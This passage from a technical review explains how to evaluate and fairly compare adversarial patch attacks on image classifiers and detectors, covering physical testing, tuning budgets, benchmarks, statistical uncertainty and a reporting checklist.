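Physical tests are hard to compare because people move and the light changes between one print and the next. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* removes much of this variation by showing its patterns on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. Each pattern can then be shown in exactly the same place. The attack groups neighbouring pixels into areas of one colour (superpixels) so that the pattern survives changes of scale.

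The tests used six figures, distances from 2 to 9 metres, and camera angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. A black screen and a screen of random noise served as controls. Each pattern's score was the detector's highest score in each frame, averaged over all frames for that pattern.

The superpixel patches beat AdvPatch at most distances and angles. They had also beaten it in the digital test, where they lowered the detector's average precision to 16.28 and 22.23, compared with 24.97 for AdvPatch. All the trained patches tended to weaken with distance. But the detector also found the figures less easily from far away when there was no patch, so a low score at 9 metres doesn't by itself show that the attack worked. The controls help separate the effect of the patch from the effect of distance.

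The results were erratic even under these conditions, with large jumps at some distances. The study also tested the patches physically on detectors that the optimiser hadn't used, but didn't publish the figures because the patches transferred too poorly. Because the protocol uses a screen, it tests the effects of the camera but not those of printing.

#### When a plain square works as well

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested printed patches in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. They used an image generator to make patches that resemble a peacock, a dog and a bear, and stuck them on a small stop sign in front of a model car's camera. They tested five distances, three patch sizes and three positions on the sign, with plain white and black squares as controls. Each measurement is the detector's average confidence over 15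 seconds. The table shows the drop in confidence for the largest size, averaged separately for the two plain squares and the three patches.

| Distance | Confidence without a patch | Drop with plain squares | Drop with naturalistic patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

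At 0.45 metres and beyond, the optimised patterns did no better than plain squares. At 0.30 metres they did better, but covering the sign accounted for most of the drop.

The smallest patches give better evidence that the pattern itself matters. At 0.30 metres, the small plain squares had almost no effect, while the small naturalistic patches lowered confidence by 0.18 on average. The pattern's contribution was therefore about 0.19 for small patches and only 0.10 for large ones. Larger patches had a stronger total effect, but more of that effect came from covering the sign. These figures are rough because confidence without a patch rose and fell irregularly with distance. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily mean the car would miss the sign.

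D'Urso and colleagues kept each pattern fixed while they changed the distance, as *AdvScene* recommends. *AdvScene* reconstructs a real scene digitally and tests one fixed patch under controlled changes of view, instead of optimising a new patch for each view.

### Projectors and phone screens

With a projector, the attacker can optimise the pattern on the object itself. Biton and colleagues project a pattern, photograph the scene, update the pattern from the photograph and repeat. The photographs capture errors in colour and lighting, so the optimiser can compensate for them.

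With DPatch and one camera lens, the detector's confidence was lower when the patch was projected than when it was printed: 0 instead of 1.00 for a stop sign, 0.16 instead of 0.96 for a toy car, and 0.15 instead of 0.65 for a cup. Outdoors, another projected attack hid a parked car completely and lowered the detector's confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39.

The projected patterns also changed the image more:

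| Patch | Average L2 | Average L∞, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised and applied digitally | 19,061 | 233 |
| Optimised digitally, then printed | 6,606 | 49 |
| Optimised and applied by projector | 26,296 | 219 |

Projection was therefore more successful than printing but changed the image more. Part of the extra L2 comes from light that spills beyond the patch. The exact ratio is doubtful, though, because the values for printed patches are lower than those for two photographs of an unchanged scene from the same type of camera (about 10,100 and 72). A visible sticker should change an image more than sensor noise does, so the two sets of measurements probably used images that were processed differently. Biton and colleagues also don't report a control with plain light, which would show how much of the success came from brightening the object.

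The best conditions are also different for a projector. The projected attack removed all of the detector's confidence on white, light grey and yellow cups, but only 45% on a blue cup. The median drop in confidence rose with distance, from 0.65% at half a metre to 76.53% at 1.5 metres. This seems to contradict D'Urso and colleagues' results, but Biton and colleagues optimised a new pattern at each distance. Beyond 1.5 metres the detector no longer found the toy car even without a patch, so a weak disturbance may have been enough at 1.5 metres. The method also needs a stationary object with a surface to project on.

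#### Does a screen make smoothness unnecessary?

Physical attacks usually include penalties for printability and smoothness. A pattern shown on a screen does not need to be printable, so the superpixel study dropped the printability penalty but kept the smoothness penalty for its main patches.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) also dropped the smoothness penalty in *From Pixels to Reality*. Their attack displays a pattern on a phone held near the mouth so that a face-recognition camera fails to identify an authorised user. They argue that smoothness matters less on a screen and that removing the penalty gives the optimiser more freedom.

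The paper's own results don't support dropping the smoothness penalty. Against a commercial camera, the version with the penalty succeeded in 56% of trials and the version without it in 48%. The penalised version also did slightly better on two online recognition systems. The camera test had five volunteers, five patches each and five trials per patch, so these rates correspond to about 70 and 60 successes out of 125. That difference could be due to chance, especially since the trials come from only five people.

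Smoothness probably still helps on a screen. Replacing paper with a phone removes the printer, but the camera still blurs fine detail, and the recognition models that Leonenkova and colleagues used for training shrink each face to 112 by 112 pixels. Finding the right strength for the penalty requires tests with the actual display, camera and distance.

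## How should a comparison of attacks be designed and reported?

A fair comparison sets every attack the same task, gives each a similar amount of tuning and computing time, and reports success over a range of similarity to the clean image. Most published tables show each attack at only one setting. Dutta and Zhang's main comparison on Swin Transformer Base reports success and similarity side by side. Every patch covered 14% of the image, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the image "toaster".

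| Attack | Limit on visible change | Success | Local SSIM | Global SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | None | 97.9% | 0.003 | 0.83 |
| LaVAN | None | 100% | 0.004 | 0.82 |
| GDPA | Visibility parameter of 0.4 | 85.1% | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Masked PGD | Budget of 16/255 | 70.5% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| IAP | Penalty, no fixed budget | 99.4% | 0.97 | 0.99 |

LaVAN (2018) makes an unrestricted patch for one image at a time. GDPA (2021) generates patches with a neural network and blends them into the image.

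### What a single operating point can show

Each row is one operating point, meaning the success and similarity that an attack reaches at one choice of settings. IAP beats both GDPA and masked PGD on both measures. At a budget of 16/255, masked PGD reaches 70.5% success and a local SSIM of 0.80, compared with 99.4% and 0.97 for IAP. If a larger budget raises masked PGD's success and lowers its similarity, as is usual, then no budget would let it match IAP on both, because a larger budget would reduce its similarity further and a smaller one would reduce its success further.

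The table can't show how large IAP's advantage is at equal similarity, or whether the other attacks used their best settings. More updates or a better step size might improve masked PGD at every budget. If masked PGD didn't use the positions that IAP finds, part of the gap may also come from placement.

Testing each attack at a single setting is much less useful when each attack does better on one measure. In Dutta and Zhang's tests on faces with ResNet-50, GDPA had a success rate of 99.1% and a local SSIM of 0.31, while IAP had a success rate of 94.5% and a local SSIM of 0.90. These results don't show whether GDPA would keep most of its success or lose nearly all of it at a less visible setting.

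Dutta and Zhang also compared the attacks at several patch sizes and reported that IAP succeeded at least as often as the other attacks at each size. Their detailed results for IAP on Swin Transformer Base allow a rough comparison at matched similarity.

| IAP's coverage | Success | Local SSIM | Global SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.640 | 0.992 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.784 | 0.991 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.896 | 0.991 |
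| 14% | 99.4% | 0.970 | 0.994 |

IAP does better than masked PGD when the two attacks are matched on local SSIM, but worse when they are matched on success. At 4% coverage, IAP's local SSIM is close to masked PGD's 0.80, and its success rate is 20 percentage points higher. At 2% coverage, IAP succeeds about as often as masked PGD (72.2% against 70.5%), but its local SSIM is lower (0.64 against 0.80). The results conflict because IAP's 2% patch has only a seventh of the area of masked PGD's and has to change each pixel more. A proper curve of success against similarity would keep coverage fixed and vary only a setting that trades one for the other.

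For masked PGD that setting is the budget, and for GDPA it's the visibility parameter. IAP has no obvious equivalent. Its penalty weight had little effect in Dutta and Zhang's test, where weights from 0 to 13 gave local SSIM between 0.943 and 0.946 and success between 98.8% and 99.1%. (None of the six weights reproduced the 0.97 in the main table, so something else probably differed between the two experiments.) The limit on updates works better for this purpose. In the earlier test, IAP with a patch covering 6% of the image did better on both measures at all seven limits than masked PGD did at 14% coverage, which is stronger evidence for IAP than the original table.

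### Success at matched similarity

The simplest way to draw a curve is to run each attack at four or five levels of its limit, plot success against local SSIM, and read off the success of each attack at the same SSIM. Another way is to record the result for each image separately. If $D_i$ is the visible change to image $i$, for example one minus its local SSIM, then success within a visible change of $d$ is

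$$\mathrm{ASR}(d)=\frac{\text{number of images where the attack succeeds and } D_i\le d}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of images. Calculating this for many values of $d$ gives a whole curve from a single run. The curve may understate what the attack can do at high similarity, because an attack with a loose limit has no reason to be subtle on easy images.

Counting image by image also prevents failures from making an attack look subtler. Suppose an attack fails on the 30 hardest images out of 100 and leaves them unchanged, with an SSIM of 1, while the other 70 have an SSIM of 0.80. The average rises to 0.86 because of the failures. In the formula above, a failed image never counts as a success, however high its SSIM.

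Some attacks search directly for the smallest successful change. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) improved one such attack, fast minimum-norm (FMN). At each update, FMN tightens its budget slightly if the altered image fools the model and loosens it if it doesn't. It returns the smallest successful change it found for each image, so plotting the curve takes no further runs.

An attack with a fixed budget needs several runs to find the smallest budget that succeeds. Mura and colleagues ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with five budgets per image, each time halving the range that could contain the smallest successful budget. This took 18 to 20 seconds on 128 small images, compared with about 5 seconds for one run of their attack. The median change was almost the same, at 0.054 and 0.053.

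These were digital attacks on whole images. The method suits patches made for one image, where a designer can tighten a limit on visible change until the attack stops working. It suits unrestricted universal patches less well, because their local similarity is close to zero on almost every background. For those patches, it is more useful to plot success against coverage or against human ratings of naturalness.

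### Equal tuning and equal compute

A curve compares attacks fairly only if each attack is near its best at every point on it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) identifies three recurring faults in published comparisons: testing attacks on different models and with different measures, using unchecked reimplementations of rival attacks, and giving attacks unequal computing budgets. Its benchmark, AttackBench, covers 102 attacks on nine neural networks and two image datasets. It too tests bounded changes to whole images instead of patches, but its rules would also work for patches.

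AttackBench allows each attack the same combined number of forward passes, in which the model processes an image, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. It keeps the best altered image the attack found within that limit, even if later updates produced worse ones.

To score an attack, AttackBench plots the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget. It then compares this curve with the lowest accuracy that any tested attack achieved at each budget. In symbols, a score of this kind is

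$$\text{optimality}=1-\frac{\int\big(R_a(\varepsilon)-R^*(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon}{\int\big(R_0-R^*(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon}$$

where $R_0$ is the model's accuracy on clean images, $R_a$ its accuracy under the attack, and $R^*$ the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved. Suppose clean accuracy is 90%, the best attacks lower it to 60%, 30% and 10% at three evenly spaced budgets, and the attack being scored lowers it to 70%, 45% and 20%. The attack falls short by 35 points in total, and an attack that did nothing would fall short by 170. Its optimality is therefore about $1-35/170$, or 0.79. The score is relative, so adding a stronger attack to the benchmark can lower the scores of the others.

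On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the APGD attack had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A researcher who used the weaker version as a baseline could easily claim an improvement that doesn't exist. Researchers can guard against this by reproducing the baseline's published result before comparing anything with it.

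Computing budgets are hard to compare if papers count only updates. Dutta and Zhang's black-box version of IAP makes 400 updates on a stand-in model and then refines the patch on the target in 200 steps, which can take 12,000 queries in total. They report a running time for the white-box version, about 19 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, but not for the attacks they compare it with.

#### How much tuning can change

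Mura and colleagues measured how much tuning alone can change an attack's performance. They combined three loss functions, three optimisers and two step-size schedules into 12 versions of FMN (not every combination was possible). For each version, they ran 32 trials of settings such as the learning rate and momentum, or 384 trials per model. They tuned the attacks this way against 12 models trained to resist attacks, nine on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested the tuned attacks on 1,000 separate images.

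The version of FMN that did best in tuning lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than the original FMN at its standard settings, depending on the model. It differed from APGD by at most 1.4 points. Tuning therefore mattered more than the choice between the two attacks, and a comparison that tuned only one of them could easily favour the weaker attack.

The choice of which result to report also affects the outcome of a comparison. Mura and colleagues state that their attack beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but they counted the best of three tuned versions on the test images for each model. The version that ranked first in tuning beat APGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four. APGD also benefited from selection on the test images, since the comparison used the better of its two versions, but a draw is the fairer reading. On ImageNet, they report only the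 version that ranked first in tuning, and it beat APGD on all three models.

Attacks can be tuned equally without each getting the same number of trials. APGD is meant to work without tuning, so it would gain little from 384 trials. But a paper can report how many trials each attack had, what ranges they covered, and how long they took. For one version of FMN, tuning took about 263 seconds, while a single run took 7.5 seconds. The 5-second run in the earlier speed comparison doesn't include tuning time.

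### Rankings change with the conditions

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that earlier studies of patch defences used different parameters, attacks and patch positions, so their results couldn't be fairly compared. They built a common person-detection benchmark with 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. It contains 94 patches and 94,000 attacked images, all 416 by 416 pixels.

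The benchmark is meant for comparing defences, but it also shows how unstable a ranking of attacks can be. The table gives the average precision for detecting people under four of the attacks, where a lower number means a stronger attack. SAC, NAPGuard and NutNet are defences that try to find and remove the patch.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
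| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 58.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

Which of the four attacks is strongest depends on the defence. AdvPatch is strongest without one, T-SEA against SAC and NutNet, and TC-EGA against NAPGuard. DM-NAP, whose patches look like natural pictures, is 37 points weaker than AdvPatch on undefended detectors but matches it against NAPGuard. Dutta and Zhang's results also vary with the defence: LaVAN succeeded on every image against an undefended ResNet-50, on 54.0% with one defence, and on 0.3% with another.

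These attacks weren't designed to get past the defences. Zheng and colleagues also tested attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence. These easily got past SAC but had little effect on a defence called PAD. An evaluator therefore has to report which defences were in place and whether the attacker knew about them.

Averages can also hide large differences. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, had nearly the same average precision over all attacks and detectors (76.5, 76.1 and 75.9), but their worst results were much further apart (55.8, 41.0 and 46.9). PAD also needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. Average success can hide similar differences between attacks, since an attack that works fairly well on every model can have the same average as one that works perfectly on half of them.

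### Which combinations are worth running?

The computing time needed to test the effect of settings grows quickly. Suppose a researcher tests three settings, such as epochs, training noise and patch size, at four levels each, with five random seeds. Testing every combination takes $4^3\times5=320$ runs, while changing one setting at a time from a shared baseline takes $(1+3\times3)\times5=50$. Pavlitskaya and colleagues needed 36 hours for a run of 500 epochs with moving patches, and the table uses that figure for every run.

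| Design | Combinations | Runs with five seeds | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of four levels | 64 | 320 | 11,520 |
| One setting at a time, four levels | 10 | 50 | 1,800 |
| Every combination of two levels | 8 | 40 | 1,440 |

On one graphics card, the two designs would take 480 days (11,520 hours) and 75 days (1,800 hours). A current card would be faster than the one Pavlitskaya and colleagues used, but the ratio between the designs would stay the same.

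#### What changing one setting at a time misses

Changing one setting at a time from a baseline can't detect interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. The perturbation budget and the number of updates interact, for example. If an attack starts from the clean pixels and moves each colour value by at most 1/255 per update, eight updates can't move any value by more than 8/255. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 then changes nothing, though with 300 updates it might change a lot. A researcher whose baseline had eight updates would wrongly conclude that the budget doesn't matter.

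If $y$ is the success rate, and its two subscripts show whether each of two settings is low (0) or high (1), the interaction is

$$I=(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00})$$

The interaction between two settings is zero when the first has the same effect whatever the second is. In Kazoom and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, described earlier, doubling the patch's width raised success by 45.7 points in the centre of the image but by only 3.7 points at random positions, an interaction of 42 points.

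Changing everything together is worse still, as in the traffic-sign study, because then even a clear difference can't be traced to any one setting.

#### Cheaper ways to find interactions

Testing every combination of two levels per setting takes 40 runs, fewer than changing one setting at a time, and it reveals interactions between settings. Each setting is low in 20 runs and high in the other 20, so each comparison is between 20 runs and 20. Changing one setting at a time compares only 5 runs with 5, which doubles the random error. However, two levels can't reveal a plateau, and success levels off with most of these settings.

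Testing in stages takes fewer runs. A researcher could first test three settings at two levels each, with two seeds for each of the eight combinations, to find the two settings that matter most. This takes 16 runs. Testing those two settings at all four levels with five seeds takes another 80. The total of 96 runs would take 3,456 hours, or 30% of the time needed to test every combination. However, two seeds may not be enough to identify the right settings.

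In a random design, each run draws its settings at random from the chosen ranges. Fifty runs test 50 different values of every setting instead of four. This works well if only one or two settings turn out to matter, because no run repeats their values.

Mura and colleagues combined random and staged search. In each set of 32 trials, they spread the first 8 over the whole range of settings. They chose the other 24 using a statistical model's predictions for untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. This is an efficient way to find a strong attack, but it's less suitable for measuring sensitivity because the trials cluster around the best settings. In one example they plot, the search mostly tried low learning rates, and the predictions became less certain at higher ones.

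Shorter runs also save time, but they can favour settings that converge quickly without giving better final results. If Pavlitskaya and colleagues had stopped their test of starting patterns early, normally distributed noise might have looked best because it converged faster, even though no pattern was best in the full test.

### Controls and separate images

A comparison also needs a control patch, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues build one into their definition of success:

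$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{n_i^{\text{adv}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right)$$

Here $n_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the number of objects the detector finds in image $i$ with the adversarial patch, and $n_i^{\text{white}}$ is the number it finds with a white patch in the same place. If the detector finds four objects with the white patch and one with the adversarial patch, that image scores 0.75. In their tests, changing the colour of the control patch made no significant difference.

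The formula never scores an image below zero, so random fluctuations can raise the ASR even when a patch has no effect. Suppose the detector finds 10 objects in every image with the white patch, but with a second harmless patch, small fluctuations leave 9 objects in half of the images and 11 in the other half. The images with 9 score 0.1 and those with 11 score 0, giving an ASR of 5%. Scoring a second harmless patch would show how much of a low ASR comes from fluctuation. A paper also has to explain how it handles images in which the detector finds nothing with the white patch, since the formula then divides by zero.

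Testing a universal patch on images that were not used to optimise it is as important as including a control. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) optimised ten patches on 20 images each and tested them on 5,000 others. Every patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, and all 127 classifiers were tested with the same patches. Three of these classifiers had also been used to optimise the patches, which succeeded most often on them, so a fair comparison has to leave those three out. The results are now dated, but the design is still a good model for comparing classifiers with little computation.

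Pintor and colleagues also report two measures of damage, the drop in accuracy and the rate of targeted success, which can lead to different conclusions. On classifiers trained to resist attacks, the patches reduced accuracy about as much as on ordinary classifiers, but they almost never produced the class the attacker wanted. Reporting only targeted success would have made these classifiers look nearly immune.

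Researchers need a third group of images for choosing settings. If they try 20 learning rates and report the one that did best on the test images, the result is too high, because the best score is partly due to luck. Mura and colleagues set aside 4,096 CIFAR-10 images for tuning, separate from the 1,000 used for testing, but picking the best of three versions afterwards brought back some of this bias. Attacks like IAP have to optimise each patch on the image they attack, but researchers can still choose the step size and penalty weights on other images.

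### How uncertain is the result?

The results from Pavlitskaya and colleagues' ten seeds differ by up to 3.75 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.2 points if the results are normally distributed. Two single runs would then have to differ by about 3.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With five seeds per setting, the averages would have to differ by about 1.8 points, and with about 13 seeds, by 1 point.

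A limited number of test images or photographs adds a second kind of uncertainty. For $n$ independent trials with a success rate of $p$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

Dutta and Zhang's printed test shows how wide this interval can be. They optimised patches to cause any wrong answer, printed them, and photographed them with five kinds of object. They took five photographs per object, 25 in total, and report an average success rate of 70%. That can't be a simple proportion of the photographs, because 70% of 25 is 17.5. The nearest possible counts are 17 and 18, and 18 successes in 25 trials give an interval of roughly 52% to 86%.

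Even this interval is probably too narrow, because photographs of the same object aren't independent. If a patch fools the classifier from one angle, it's more likely to do so from the next. With $m$ photographs per object and a correlation of $r$ between them, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between photographs of the same object would reduce the 25 photographs to about 8 effective trials and widen the interval to about 39% to 91%. Adding new objects would help much more than taking more photographs of the same five. Dutta and Zhang also don't report a control with a harmless sticker, so covering the object may have caused some of the errors. The test shows that printed patches made with their method can work, but it is far too small to compare them with another attack. Measuring a rate near 70% to within 5 points takes about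 320 independent trials.

When two attacks are tested on the same images, it's better to compare their results image by image than to check whether the intervals for their success rates overlap. On Swin Transformer Base, LaVAN succeeded on all 1,000 images and IAP on 994. Their intervals, 99.6% to 100% and 98.7% to 99.7%, overlap slightly, but on all six images where the results differ, LaVAN succeeded and IAP failed. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeded on such an image, the same attack would succeed on all six only 1 time in 32. So LaVAN's success rate is probably a little higher, though the difference hardly matters given how visible its patches are.

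Physical tests have so many conditions that covering every combination is rarely possible. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at three distances, at five light levels and from a range of angles, but took only 540 frames, or 18 per patch. Distance and light alone make 15 combinations, so 18 frames can't cover each one from several angles. The researcher should therefore spread the conditions evenly over the patches, so that one attack doesn't get most of the bright or distant photographs.

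### What to report

The following list covers what a reader needs in order to compare one attack with another:

- The goal of the attack, the formula for success, and which images count, such as only those that the model classifies correctly without a patch.
- The model and its exact version, any defence, and what the attacker knows about both.
- The patch's size in pixels, its coverage, its shape, and how the attack chooses its position.
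- The number of updates, the batch size, the step size, the stopping rule and any restarts.
- Every clipping threshold and noise level, with its units and the step at which it applies.
- Forward and backward passes or queries per patch, and the number of tuning trials for each attack, including the rivals.
- The source of each rival's code, and how closely it reproduces that rival's published result.
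- Success at several levels of similarity, with local and global scores and the version of each measure.
- A harmless patch of the same size in the same positions.
- Which images served for training, tuning and testing.
- The number of seeds, the spread between them, and an interval for every success rate.
- For physical tests, the printer or display, the camera, the distances, angles and lighting, and the number of separate objects and prints.
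- The result for every image, so that others can draw their own curves and compare attacks image by image.

The table below shows how the main results might look, but **all of its numbers are invented**. It compares two imaginary attacks, A and B, each meant to cause any wrong classification with a patch covering 6% of the image. Both attacks had 50 tuning trials on 500 images and an equal number of passes. The digital tests use 1,000 other images and five seeds, and the physical tests use 100 objects with one photograph each.

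| Patch | Budget | Local / global SSIM | Digital success, mean (range over seeds) | Printed success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | None | 0.10 / 0.95 | 4% | 3% (1–8%) |
| A | 8/255 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 61% (59–63%) | 22% (15–31%) |
| B | 12/255 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 70% (67–72%) | 19% (13–28%) |
| A | 16/255 | 0.70 / 0.98 | 78% (76–80%) | 41% (32–51%) |
| B | 24/255 | 0.70 / 0.98 | 80% (78–83%) | 44% (35–54%) |

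In the digital test, B clearly beats A at a local SSIM of 0.90, but its lead at 0.70 is too small to be sure of. The printed results don't show a clear difference between the two attacks at either level. If the table had instead compared them at similar budgets, with A at 16/255 and B at 12/255, A would have appeared stronger.
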